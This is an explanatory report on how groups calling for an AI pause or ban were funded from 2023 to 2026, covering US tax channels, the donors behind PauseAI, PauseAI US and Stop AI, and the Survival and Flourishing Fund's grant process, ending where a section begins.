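# How Money Reached Groups Calling for an AI Pause or Ban, 2023–2025

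## What the groups ask for and how money can reach them

Since 2023, a small number of nonprofits, mostly in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, have asked governments to stop companies from building the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), either for a time or until strict conditions are met. They fear superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because nobody yet knows how to control it. They protest, lobby, advertise and publish. Their funding has come from a few very rich individuals, a few grantmaking organizations, and a larger number of donors who give hundreds or thousands of dollars each.

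How much money a group can raise, and from whom, depends partly on its message and partly on tax law. American law in particular treats money for lobbying quite differently from money for public education.

### The range of demands

The mildest restraint is a pause, a temporary stop to training the most capable systems. PauseAI (2024), a protest network, asked for a halt to training anything more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. It thought one country, or even California, could start alone, but it wanted a global pause because it did not expect anyone to hold back for long while rivals carried on. By 2026 PauseAI was calling the pause "an instrument, not our end goal" and had tied the demand to a binding treaty.

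A prohibition goes further than a pause because it has no end date. On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The ban could be lifted only once there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, as well as strong public support (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) draws on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to set out a treaty that is harder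 to read that way. Under it, an international body would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict research.

Some proposals sit in between. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty under which a pause would begin only once government safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable.

Advocates of regulation, by contrast, would let development continue under rules. The standard example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The governor vetoed it. Encode, an organization of high school and college students, co-sponsored the bill, according to Ben and Severin, two organizers who surveyed outreach groups in 2025. The Center for AI Policy also advocated regulation, in Washington. Green-Lowe, its executive director, described its mission as convincing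 Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation.

These categories overlap in practice, so a donor cannot always tell which demand a gift will advance. PauseAI US asks for an international treaty to pause frontier AI, but it expects to do most of its good by making moderate measures easier to pass. It also ran workshops where volunteers wrote to California legislators during the hearings on SB 1047. Someone who gave to PauseAI US to support a pause was therefore partly funding advocacy for ordinary regulation.

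### The groups

| Group | Founded | Country | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2000 | United States | Treaty banning large-scale AI training |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | United States | Pause (2023), prohibition (2025) |
| PauseAI | 2023 | Netherlands | Global pause |
| ControlAI | 2023 | United Kingdom | No development of superintelligence |
| Center for AI Policy | 2023 | United States | Federal safety legislation |
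| PauseAI US | 2024 | United States | Treaty to pause frontier AI |
| Stop AI | 2024 | United States | No artificial general intelligence |

The groups differ more in their tactics than in their demands. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, from November 2025, is a useful overview, though Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and FLI funds its publisher. The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI, taking the idea from FLI's open letter of March 2023. Its local groups hold small, legal protests. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted to break the law, and when PauseAI's leaders refused, the two founded Stop AI, whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. ControlAI, an offshoot of the AI startup Conjecture, buys advertising and visits members of parliament but holds no demonstrations.

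The name "PauseAI" also covers several legal bodies. PauseAI US registered in California on January 24, 2024, according to an older copy of PauseAI's page. PauseAI's *Legal Information* dates the Dutch foundation to February 13, 2024. Each raises its own funds, so a gift to one does not fund the other.

### Who paid for AI safety before 2023

At first, a few private donors funded work on the dangers of AI as a hobby. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the work to MIRI, which set out in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI and turned to its dangers in 2005. Elon Musk's $10 million gift to FLI in 2015 was large for the time. Open Philanthropy began a program on AI risk in 2016 and had granted the field a total of $330 million by 2023. It came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most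 good.

Open Philanthropy recommended the grants, and most of the money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Around 2024, one insider estimated that Good Ventures supplied over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, excluding governments and companies, and often about 80 percent of a single organization's funding. These figures are rough, but recipients' own disclosures are consistent with them. The *Conflict of Interest* page of GovAI, an AI policy research center, states that most of its funding to date came from Open Philanthropy.

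Other sources included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had been distributing money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn since 2019. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave FLI a very large donation in 2021. The FTX Future Fund opened in early 2022 and closed that November when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. Several new grantmakers appeared in 2023, and *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* put the combined commitments of four of them at $8.5 to $9.7 million for the year, but there was no way to tell how much of that was additional money.

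A group founded in 2023 to demand a pause entered a field with one dominant funder, which mostly avoided funding such work. If that funder refused a group, the group lost access to much of the available money, whatever the reason.

### The legal channels

An American group that wants to campaign usually picks between two tax categories, whose names come from paragraphs of the tax code.

A 501(c)(3) is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, it must stay out of elections altogether and keep lobbying to an insubstantial part of its activities. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022) explains two ways of measuring whether lobbying is insubstantial. By default, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) weighs all the circumstances, including volunteers' time. Courts have declined to name a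 percentage, but one court accepted lobbying that made up less than 5 percent of a group's activities, and another found 16 to 20 percent of spending too much.

A charity can instead choose a formula that lets it spend on lobbying 20 percent of the first $500,000 of its yearly spending, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. Only a quarter of this allowance may go to grassroots lobbying, or urging the public to press legislators. Congress set these dollar amounts in 1976, and Political Law Briefing (2026) still lists the same brackets.

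The formula suits a small group with many volunteers because it counts money, not hours. PauseAI US chose it. Its planned costs of roughly $300,000 a year would allow about $60,000 of lobbying, of which $15,000 could go to grassroots work. The grassroots limit is the more restrictive one for PauseAI US, whose method is getting citizens to write to their representatives. But lobbying here covers only legislation, so asking an official to write a regulation generally does not count, and neither does nonpartisan research on a bill. A film about extinction risk that asks for no law probably would not count either.

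A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organization, can lobby without limit as long as the lobbying serves its purpose. It can also take part in elections if that is not its main activity. Its donors get no charitable deduction. According to its *About Us* page, ControlAI is a 501(c)(4) in the United States and a nonprofit company in Britain. Other groups pair a charity, which does the teaching, with a sister 501(c)(4), which does the lobbying.

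Foundations complicate things. A private foundation is a charity that draws its money from one or a few sources, typically a family, and it pays a penalty tax if it spends on lobbying. It can still support a public charity that lobbies. According to the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a general grant escapes the tax if the foundation has not earmarked it for lobbying, even when the charity later spends it on exactly that. No such room exists for a 501(c)(4). Alliance for Justice's *Can a Private Foundation Make a Grant to a Non-Public Charity?* (2024) sets out what the foundation must do:

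1. Look into the recipient's managers and its record with earlier grants.
2. Sign an agreement that restricts the money to charitable purposes and rules out lobbying.
3. Collect reports on the spending and describe the grant in its own tax return.

The effect is a little perverse, because a foundation's money can end up funding lobbying by a charity, which may lobby only a little, but not by the kind of organization that may lobby without limit.

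Donor-advised funds face much the same obstacle. Such a fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor takes the tax deduction when paying in and later recommends where the money should go. The Council on Foundations' *Taxable Distributions for Donor-Advised Funds* explains that these accounts can never pay individuals, and can pay a 501(c)(4) only if the sponsor follows similar inquiry, contract and reporting requirements. A sponsor that skips those steps owes a penalty of 20 percent of the grant. A sponsor with thousands of accounts has little reason to take on these requirements for one small advocacy group.

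Two other channels help groups that are new or unpopular. Under fiscal sponsorship, an established charity accepts tax-deductible gifts for a project that lacks charity status. Manifund, an online funding platform, did this for PauseAI US and kept 5 percent. Under regranting, a donor gives a budget to a chosen individual, who decides which projects to fund, so a group that a committee would reject needs to persuade only that person.

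In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, Holly Elmore describes using most of these routes in turn. She began as a lone organizer, living on gifts of about $400 to $10,000 from people who did not need the tax deduction. She then received an individual grant from Lightspeed Grants, one of the new grantmakers of 2023. After that, she used Manifund as a fiscal sponsor so she could apply to foundations while setting up a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(4), which she said could take more than a year and a half.

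### One gift of $100,000

A hypothetical American donor has $100,000 in the bank and wants to support restraint on AI. Her top income tax rate is 35 percent, and she can deduct her gifts in full.

Say she gives it to a charity that has elected the lobbying formula and has no other money that year. Her tax bill falls by $35,000, so the gift costs her $65,000. The charity gets $100,000, or $95,000 if the money comes through a fiscal sponsor that charges 5 percent. If it gets the full $100,000, it may spend up to $20,000 on lobbying, including no more than $5,000 on urging the public to contact Congress. The remaining $80,000 can pay for research, videos or training volunteers. If the charity spends $30,000 on lobbying, the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* puts the tax at 25 percent of the excess, or $2,500. A charity that overspends heavily over several years can lose its exemption. Marking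 the check "for lobbying" would not help, because the donor would then lose the deduction.

If she gives to a 501(c)(4) instead, she can't deduct the gift, so it costs her the full $100,000, but the organization can spend all of it on lobbying.

The better choice depends on what she wants to fund. Giving through the charity costs her $65,000 for $100,000 of mostly educational work. If she only wants to fund lobbying, the 501(c)(4) is the better choice, because each dollar of lobbying costs her $1 there and $3.25 through the charity, although the $3.25 also pays for some of the charity's other work.

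If the $100,000 had already been in a family foundation or a donor-advised fund, she would have taken her deduction years ago. The foundation or fund could give the money to the charity as general support, but could give it to the 501(c)(4) only if the group promised not to lobby with it, and lobbying is much of what such a group wants money for. The group therefore depends heavily on people willing to give from their own taxed income, and there are far fewer of them than there are foundations and funds with money already set aside.

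### What the records show

An American nonprofit's annual tax return, the Form 990, is public and shows its income, spending and reported lobbying, but not its donors' names. Only private foundations and political committees must publish those, as the Joint Committee on Taxation explains. Since 2020, a 501(c)(4) has had to tell the IRS only the amounts its large donors gave, not their names. A group that normally takes in $50,000 a year or less can file a short notice with no real accounts. The personal gifts that Elmore first lived on would not appear in any nonprofit's return.

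Sometimes a grant can be traced through the giver, because a private foundation must list whom it paid. Money given through a donor-advised fund can't be traced this way, because the fund's sponsor reports the grants from all its accounts together, without saying which account paid for which (Flannery and Mittendorf, 2025, *Are Donor-Advised Funds Facilitating Opaque Giving to Politically Engaged Charities?*). In American tax returns from 2020 to 2022, Flannery and Mittendorf found that these sponsors supported charities involved in lobbying or politics at nearly 1.7 times the rate of other givers. The difference was larger for sponsors that got more of their revenue from private foundations. This is consistent with foundations using the accounts to avoid disclosure, but it is a correlation, and the study did not single out AI groups.

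Funders' own databases fill some of the gap, but they cover only what funders choose to publish. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest, credits Coefficient Giving with about $400 million for AI safety in 2025, counting only listed grants, and gives no figure for unlisted ones. It also warns that some money is counted twice, since one funder may pay another that then makes the grant. Totals for recipients therefore tend to be too low, while totals for the whole field can be too low or too high.

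The records also come late. With an extension, an American nonprofit whose year ends in December can file its return as late as the following November. The Dutch PauseAI foundation chose a first accounting period from February 2024 to the end of 2025, with a report due within six months after that, so its first accounts could be published more than two years after the first gifts they cover.

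## PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI: small donors, then one foundation

The donation page of PauseAI, the Dutch foundation, links to a list of donors and amounts, which an American nonprofit's tax return leaves out. The stated total had reached €715,000 by December 2, 2025.

| Source | Amount | Share of total | Share without FLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | €422,961 | 59% | – |
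| Greg Colbourn | €95,000 | 13% | 33% |
| Conjointly | €83,000 | 12% | 28% |
| Lightspeed Grants | €45,938 | 6% | 16% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | €9,463 | 1% | 3% |
| Everyone else | about €59,000 | 8% | 20% |

The Lightspeed figure combines €18,410 given directly and €27,528 given through Colbourn. The individual gifts add up to slightly more than the stated total, so the shares are approximate.

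PauseAI's funding is very concentrated for a movement that runs on volunteers. Without FLI, €292,000 remains, and Colbourn and Conjointly gave 61 percent of it. Colbourn's own gifts and the Lightspeed money he passed on made up 42 percent of that €292,000. Gifts from ordinary supporters are included in the last row. Even if that row contains only small gifts, ordinary supporters gave at most about one euro in twelve.

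PauseAI announced FLI's funding in September 2025, more than two years after the group's first protest (PauseAI, 2025). It immediately advertised paid jobs for a policy director, a community manager, and leaders of the British and French chapters. Less than a year earlier, it had no full-time employees.

### The donors before FLI

Greg Colbourn runs the EA Hotel, which has recently focused on supporting people who work on AI safety, according to *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (Dickens, 2024), another individual donor's review of AI policy groups. In November 2024 Colbourn gave PauseAI US one bitcoin, then worth about $90,000, and said he meant to give the Dutch foundation a similar amount. The €95,000 on the foundation's list suggests that he did.

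He explained his reasons in a comment on an appeal by PauseAI US (2024). He thought a global moratorium was almost the only way anyone would survive the next five to ten years. He had given up on the technical research that most AI safety funders preferred, because he saw little progress there even in theory. "There's no point being rich when the world ends," he wrote, and he urged anyone with a net worth of seven figures or more to give on the same scale. His reasoning is coherent but depends heavily on the deadline, since someone who expects thirty more years, or thinks extinction unlikely, has many other uses for $90,000.

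Colbourn gave the bitcoin itself instead of selling it first, and said this let him donate about 32 percent more. That fits Britain's top capital gains tax rate of 24 percent. If he had sold a coin that was almost all profit, he would have kept about $68,400 of the $90,000, and $90,000 is about 32 percent more than that.

Colbourn also tried to recruit other donors. In *Funding circle aimed at slowing down AI*, he proposed a group whose members would put in around $100,000 each. They would read one another's evaluations of applicants and could then change how much they gave, or withdraw entirely. A reader later asked whether he had gone ahead with it. If he did, there is little sign of it in PauseAI's funding, since no other individual can have given more than about €59,000.

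Conjointly is an Australian market-research company. Its founder, Nik Samoylov, started the Campaign for AI Safety in 2023, which ran public marketing about extinction risk until it merged into Existential Risk Observatory in early 2024. The company's gift looks like a continuation of Samoylov's own campaigning. Both of PauseAI's main early donors had therefore argued publicly for restraint before donating, so PauseAI hadn't needed to win them over.

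### PauseAI US loses its main grant

Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, was researching wild animal welfare at a think tank when she turned to organizing. Members of Giving What We Can, who pledge a tenth of their income to charity, gave the early gifts that let her quit that job. Those gifts and the Lightspeed grant supported her until she could apply to larger funders. Elmore wrote that in fundraising "the rich get richer," because it rewards organizations that already have a track record and staff time for applications.

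She was also, in effect, a donor. PauseAI US owed her for work she did before it formally existed, and she skipped further pay when it couldn't afford to pay her. She also gave back a considerable part of her salary.

In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) made PauseAI US several speculation grants, small early awards from individual advisers. Elmore expected more from the main round but got nothing. She had just hired Lee Green as director of operations, the group's third full-time position including her own, and the group had money only until the end of December. She said Open Philanthropy would not fund her group "for political reasons."

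The November appeal asked for $150,000 to keep PauseAI US running until the middle of 2025. Salaries came to $260,000 a year, nearly nine-tenths of the budget. Events cost at most $15,000 and operations about $24,000, so there was little to cut except staff. Asked what would happen if the money didn't come, Elmore described a minimal PauseAI US that would pay her enough to live in the San Francisco Bay Area and keep a few activities going while she raised funds.

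Readers asked how to interpret SFF's decision. One, raising the problem of adverse selection, wrote that a rejection from an informed funder may be evidence that a project is weak, but that if everyone defers to the same few grantmakers, good projects can fail because of one mistaken judgment. Elmore couldn't explain the decision because she had received no feedback yet. Some commenters suspected that Jaan Tallinn's investments in DeepMind and Anthropic had influenced it. Another replied that Tallinn had mostly unrelated reasons for leaving grant decisions to others. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence about this particular decision.

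Elmore also asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to back PauseAI US in their Donation Election, a vote on how to divide a pot of money. The group's main rival was the Animal Welfare Fund, to which she had often donated. She argued that a vote would help PauseAI US more, because the fund was in no danger of shrinking to a single person, while a new political group could not get money from many of the usual charitable sources.

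The fundraiser appealed to many small donors, but $90,000 of the $100,000 it raised was Colbourn's bitcoin. Small donors' support still had some value as a signal. On PauseAI US's fundraising page, one contributor said he had increased his gift after seeing PauseAI US ahead of the other groups working on extinction risk in the early voting. He thought broad support complemented large donors' gifts.

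The Future of Life Institute (FLI) eventually funded PauseAI US as well. FLI's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a $200,000 grant, about two-thirds of the group's annual spending at the 2024 rate. The stated purpose is public awareness and community engagement, with no mention of lobbying. FLI published the entry on May 12, 2026, without saying when it made the grant. It was probably recent, because as late as November 2025 Michael Dickens gave the lack of grantmaker support as a reason to donate to PauseAI US.

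### How one donor chose a pause

For more than a decade, Dickens had given mainly to animal welfare and to research on which causes matter most. In 2024 he decided that AI was the most important risk to human survival and that policy was a better use of his money than technical research.

He compared a donation to research with a vote, because it matters only if it pushes total spending past the amount needed to make AI safe. His middle guesses were that success would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion. If he had been fairly sure of both numbers, one more gift would have had almost no chance of tipping the outcome. But he was very unsure of both, and the wide, fat-tailed distributions around them overlap a good deal, so a gift to research kept some value.

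On these inputs, a gift to policy still did about three times as much good. Slightly more pessimistic inputs raised the ratio above 1,000, and it fell below one if researchers had close to an even chance of succeeding without government action. Dickens admitted that he had made up the numbers and had chosen policy before he built the model. He would have adjusted the model if it had disagreed with his choice. The model is useful for understanding what he believed, but it is weak evidence that he was right.

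He then reviewed 28 organizations, spending an hour or two on each. He generally avoided anything Open Philanthropy had funded, because he thought it preferred respectable groups that played down the risk of extinction. He saw institutions' dislike of protests as a reason to support protests, because it left more for an individual to do. He was skeptical of research on whether protests work, because sociology has a poor record of replication, but he found the evidence somewhat stronger than he expected.

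Some donors deliberately look for work that the dominant funder refuses to support, which complicates the idea that one such funder can deprive a cause of money. But Dickens planned to give PauseAI US $30,000, a tenth of what the group spent in a year.

He also gave $5,000 each to the Dutch foundation and the AI Safety and Governance Fund, a tiny project that tests messages about AI risk. He ranked that project first but didn't want to supply too much of its budget. He preferred PauseAI US to the Dutch foundation because most of the large AI companies are American. When he asked on the fundraising page how to choose between the two, Elmore recommended her own group while acknowledging her bias. She said she had three full-time employees, whereas Joep Meindertsma was running the Dutch organization while also running a company, and relied on volunteers in leading positions.

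Colbourn's gift left only about $10,000 of the Manifund total for everyone else, so if Dickens gave the full $30,000, he must have given most of it outside Manifund. Grantable's *Pauseai Us*, a profile compiled from tax returns, lists a single grant for 2024, $100,000 from Manifold for Charity, the legal entity behind Manifund. It does not mention either man or SFF's speculation grants.

Dickens invited readers to change his mind before he sent most of the money. The blogger Scott Alexander, who was undecided about pause campaigns, wrote the longest reply. Dickens had listed people who joined AI companies or sought influence and achieved nothing, or made things worse. Alexander thought these examples were badly chosen. He answered that a large share of all good things have happened because someone first gained power inside a system, as when Abraham Lincoln ended slavery from within a government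 that had enforced it. Dickens said this had made him less certain.

Alexander's other argument was about goodwill. He suspected that the best chance of a good outcome would come late, when AI systems were rapidly improving one another and a company's executives had to decide how much computing power to devote to safety. They might devote more if people they respected admired safety, and less if they associated it with a hated political enemy. In that case, even five successful bills like SB 1047 might do more harm than good. He wanted activism that achieved a lot relative to the goodwill it used up, and groundwork for a pause campaign later, when the danger would be more obvious.

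Dickens objected that this requires several strong assumptions: that making AI safe is fairly easy, that progress will be slow enough for such meetings to matter, and that company leaders are open to persuasion. Alexander agreed that the transition would need to be slow, lasting perhaps a year. He thought the assumption about persuasion was almost trivially true, since the companies already have safety teams and presumably argue about those teams' budgets. Another reader asked why so many safety-minded employees had left OpenAI if staying inside was so valuable.

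The disagreement is about who will make the important decision. If legislators make it, protests and letters from voters are relevant and a company's irritation doesn't matter much, but a campaign against executives could do harm if they are the ones deciding. Dickens favored pause protests but didn't think they would work, and said he was picking "whichever bad plan seems the least bad."

A year later, he planned a $40,000 gift to the same group. He had studied the evidence on protests again and become fairly confident that peaceful ones help, although the good studies covered nationwide protests, not gatherings of a few dozen people. He had also come to think that PauseAI US's letter-writing campaigns might be its most important work. Tax law influenced his choice too. Most of his charitable money was in a donor-advised fund, so he considered charities such as PauseAI US separately from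 political groups that the fund could not support.

### Stop AI

Stop AI's income is not publicly known. Its tactics rule out many potential donors. In 1975 the Internal Revenue Service refused both 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) status to an antiwar group that urged demonstrators to break local ordinances. An American group that plans to block doors and roads can expect the same difficulty getting tax-exempt status, and foundations and donor-advised funds find it much harder to support groups without it.

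The remaining potential donors were individuals. Dickens was happy to fund protests and liked that institutions disapproved of them, but he put Stop AI on the list of groups he would not fund. He thought disruption might be unusually effective but could just as easily turn the public against the cause. In an interview he heard, the founders said they blocked OpenAI's entrance to obstruct the company's work. When asked why they also blocked traffic, they gave a different reason, which was to raise awareness. Dickens could see a case for blocking the office but a much weaker one for blocking the road. He later read research on disruptive protest and found the results mixed.

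Some organizers argue instead that donors should seed many groups, including Stop AI, so that the groups are ready to act when AI companies are financially weak. They think it is a mistake to wait until a group has proved itself, because the opportunity may have passed by then.

Donors had reason to worry about Stop AI's stability. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that co-founder Sam Kirchner disappeared in late 2025 after allegedly assaulting another of the group's leaders during an internal dispute, in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to stay inside after callers told police that he had threatened to kill people there. The other founder, Guido Reichstadter, went to jail in December for allegedly violating a court order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. Stop AI says it removed both men in 2025 and remains committed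 to nonviolence. It now has five leaders and still protests outside AI companies in San Francisco.

### What the money bought

PauseAI spent its early money in small amounts. *PauseAI Roadmap and Funding Scenarios* records more than €40,000 in microgrants for volunteers' projects. Google gave PauseAI advertising worth $10,000 a month. Volunteers could apply for stipends, but Elmore disliked this arrangement. She wanted to pay employees to direct volunteers toward protests and lobbying.

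In 2025 PauseAI held a training weekend in London for more than 50 people and protested outside Google DeepMind's office there. It also got 60 British politicians from more than ten parties to sign a letter accusing DeepMind of breaking a safety commitment. That letter is probably the best evidence of political reach from this period, because elected politicians put their names to it. But it concerned a promise the company had already made, so signing it was a much smaller step than supporting a pause would have been.

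PauseAI US employed one lobbyist, Felix De Simone, who had worked on state environmental campaigns. Between August and November 2024 he spoke with 16 congressional offices, focusing on committees that deal with technology. He reported that in many of these meetings the staff were hearing about AI escaping human control for the first time. He planned to reach more than 50 other offices in the next six months.

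A prospective donor asked why a protest group should lobby when the Center for AI Policy and others were already doing so. Besides expecting a pause campaign to help more moderate measures, Elmore said her group drew its authority from its supporters rather than from prestige or expense. De Simone added that the other groups mostly worked on domestic rules, while he was arguing for an international treaty. Both arguments are plausible, but counting meetings can't confirm either.

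A larger result came in 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. PauseAI's volunteers had contacted senators about it, as had people from other groups, but it is hard to credit any one group for such a lopsided vote. The vote preserved the states' power to regulate AI but did not pause AI development.

By early 2026 the Dutch foundation had a paid executive team led by Maxime Fournes, who had been an unpaid organizer in France. In February around 300 people marched past AI company offices in London, in what organizers called the largest AI safety protest so far. Eight members of the European Parliament attended a conference there the same month. PauseAI's chapters had planned much of this before the new team arrived, so these events are weak evidence of what the salaries achieved.

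### Short of money again in 2026

In June 2026, nine months after it announced FLI's support, PauseAI expected to run out of money in October. It needed about $300,000 a year to keep its executive team and estimated that its growth plan would cost about $1 million. Among other roles, it wanted to hire a fundraising director so that its survival would no longer depend on a single grant. It put its total budget since 2023 at under $600,000, less than the €715,000 in gifts it had listed six months earlier. The lower figure may cover only spending, or FLI may have been paying in installments.

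The French chapter supported itself another way, through more than a hundred paying members, and employed its own staff. PauseAI UK was less secure. When it appealed for core funding in 2026, it had about three months of money left at its minimum level of spending and had raised around £13,000 from individuals in the previous two months.

On April 10, 2026, a man allegedly tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The 20-year-old suspect had joined PauseAI's public Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which, according to PauseAI, explicitly called for violence. He had also joined Stop AI's online forum and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after being told it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

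Goldman quoted two researchers who disagreed about responsibility. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a longtime critic of the groups, argued that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology, and thought that ignoring the peaceful groups could increase resentment. PauseAI can vet its volunteers but not everyone who joins an open chat server, which is a difficulty for donors. There is no public evidence that either group lost a particular gift because of the attack.

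Many donors wanted to stay anonymous. A large part of the money available to PauseAI UK came on the condition that the donors' names stay private. Its director, Joseph Miller, listed some legitimate reasons. Donors might work for an AI company and fear retaliation, or support political candidates whom the industry's super PACs could then attack. Others might fund policy experts who don't want to be associated with protesters.

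But secrecy is awkward for a group whose influence depends on representing ordinary people. An investor could be secretly paying it to attack a rival company, for example, or to push down share prices. PauseAI UK therefore decided that it must know its donors even when the public does not:

- Above £1,000, donors give their name, email address and country, and the group checks for sanctions, political office and notoriety.
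- Above £10,000, they also explain where the money comes from, whether they are acting for anyone else, and whether they have major financial interests in AI.
- The board decides whether to accept the money, and returns it if the donor tries to influence strategy.

Advisers who guide other people's donations go through a similar review. Miller rejected gifts that are anonymous even to the group, because outsiders could never verify that it didn't know the source. He also noted that, to protect its donors, PauseAI UK must refuse to say who has turned it down, because so few people fund this work that others could identify the donors by elimination.

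These rules would probably catch a clumsy attempt to buy influence. They offer less reassurance to outsiders, who have to trust a four-person board that includes Miller and Meindertsma. The Dutch foundation's list lets anyone see that FLI supplied most of its money and judge the relationship for themselves. Miller would have preferred full disclosure too, but he wrote that "beggars can't be choosers" and thought the group needed money too much to insist on it.

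By late November the complaint had spread well beyond PauseAI. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) described grassroots groups, both 501(c)(3) charities and 501(c)(4) lobbying organizations, as very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety. Vael Gates had founded one such group, Humans in Control, and the organizations wrote most of their own descriptions for the post, so it is an insider's case for more money. Gates argued that groups always close to running out of money become cautious and stop attempting the ambitious work they exist to do, an effect that annual totals don't show. Money that arrives months later may come too late to change that, Gates added.

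## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: early grants to advocacy

PauseAI US expected a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in late 2024 but didn't get it. The money would have come from Jaan Tallinn, but the decision probably wasn't his, because SFF leaves most of the judgment to a panel of advisers that changes from round to round. By early 2026 SFF had organized about $152 million in grants, $109 million of it in 2023 to 2025, according to a copy of its home page kept by Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk. Tallinn was the only funder of the 2024 and 2025 rounds. FLI also put money into both 2023 rounds, but SFF lists no FLI grant to a pause group in either.

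### From application to grant

SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". It describes the steps in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*:

1. An organization files one application, which asks for both a fast grant and a place in the next main round.
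2. Any of about 40 "speculators" can award it a speculation grant, sometimes within a week. SFF guarantees a hearing in the main round only to applicants that have one.
3. Each adviser on the main panel draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good every further dollar would do.
4. The advisers discuss the applicants and revise their curves.
5. Tallinn draws similar curves for the advisers, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.
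6. Software converts all the curves into amounts, which Tallinn can still adjust.

In 2023, the software had advisers take turns putting some money wherever they thought it would do the most good (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2023). Since 2024, SFF has had twelve advisers in three groups: six on a main track, three on a freedom track and three on a fairness track. SFF also added a "synthetic mean recommender", an imaginary adviser whose curves are the average of everyone else's.

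The process generally favors projects that excite at least one adviser over projects that everybody mildly likes. Advisers can publicly disown a grant they object to, but the grant may still go ahead. In 2024, the fund recommended $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute despite more than one such objection.

### An invented round

Suppose Tallinn has $300,000 to give and trusts three advisers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, equally. Each directs $100,000 in steps of $50,000. The table shows how much good, on a scale from 0 to 1, each adviser thinks a dollar would do within an applicant's first $50,000. Each further $50,000 the applicant receives, from any adviser, is rated 0.1 lower than the last, but never below zero.

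| Applicant | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Policy institute | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Protest group | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

On the first turn, Ana funds the lab, Ben funds the institute and Chloe funds the protest group. On the second, Ana rates the lab's next $50,000 at 0.8 and the institute's at 0.5, so she funds the lab again. Ben and Chloe stay with their favorites for the same reason. Each applicant ends up with $100,000, even though two of the three advisers thought the protest group was worth nothing.

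Averaging the ratings would have given the lab and the institute $150,000 each and the protest group nothing. The protest group's average rating is 0.3, while the other two both start at 0.6 and are still at 0.4 for their third $50,000. The synthetic mean recommender averages ratings this way, but it directed only about a tenth of the money in 2024 and 2025.

Tallinn's weighting also affects the size of grants. If he trusted Chloe less and moved $50,000 of her share to Ana, the protest group's grant would fall by half.

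If two speculators had already given the protest group $20,000 each, SFF would count that $40,000 toward whatever the main round recommends. If the panel recommended $100,000, the group would receive another $60,000. If the panel recommended less than $40,000, the group would keep what it has and get no more. SFF writes the additional payment as max(0, Z − Y), where Z is the recommendation and Y is the speculation grant. If someone who shares Ana's opinions took Chloe's place, the recommendation would drop to zero, even though nothing about the protest group had changed.

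PauseAI US had the same experience in 2024, although nobody has published how the panel rated it. Scott Alexander, one of the six main-track advisers that year, was undecided about pause campaigns, but that doesn't show how he rated the group, and there were eleven other advisers.

Speculators have their own reason to be careful about such groups, because each has a budget, typically $400,000, that SFF refills after the main round according to how highly the panel values the speculator's grants. In SFF's example, a speculator, Alice, starts with $200,000 and recommends a $50,000 grant, which the panel values at $33,000. Tallinn has chosen to triple such values that year, so SFF adds $99,000 to her remaining $150,000, bringing her budget to $249,000. If the panel had considered the grant worthless, she would have been left with $150,000.

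Alice can back groups that the panel is unlikely to value, but if she does so often, she will run out of budget. So a speculator with an unpopular opinion can act on it within one round but tends to lose influence over several. The public list of speculators from February 2025 includes two supporters of a ban, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, but it doesn't show which speculators backed PauseAI US.

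### What advocacy groups received

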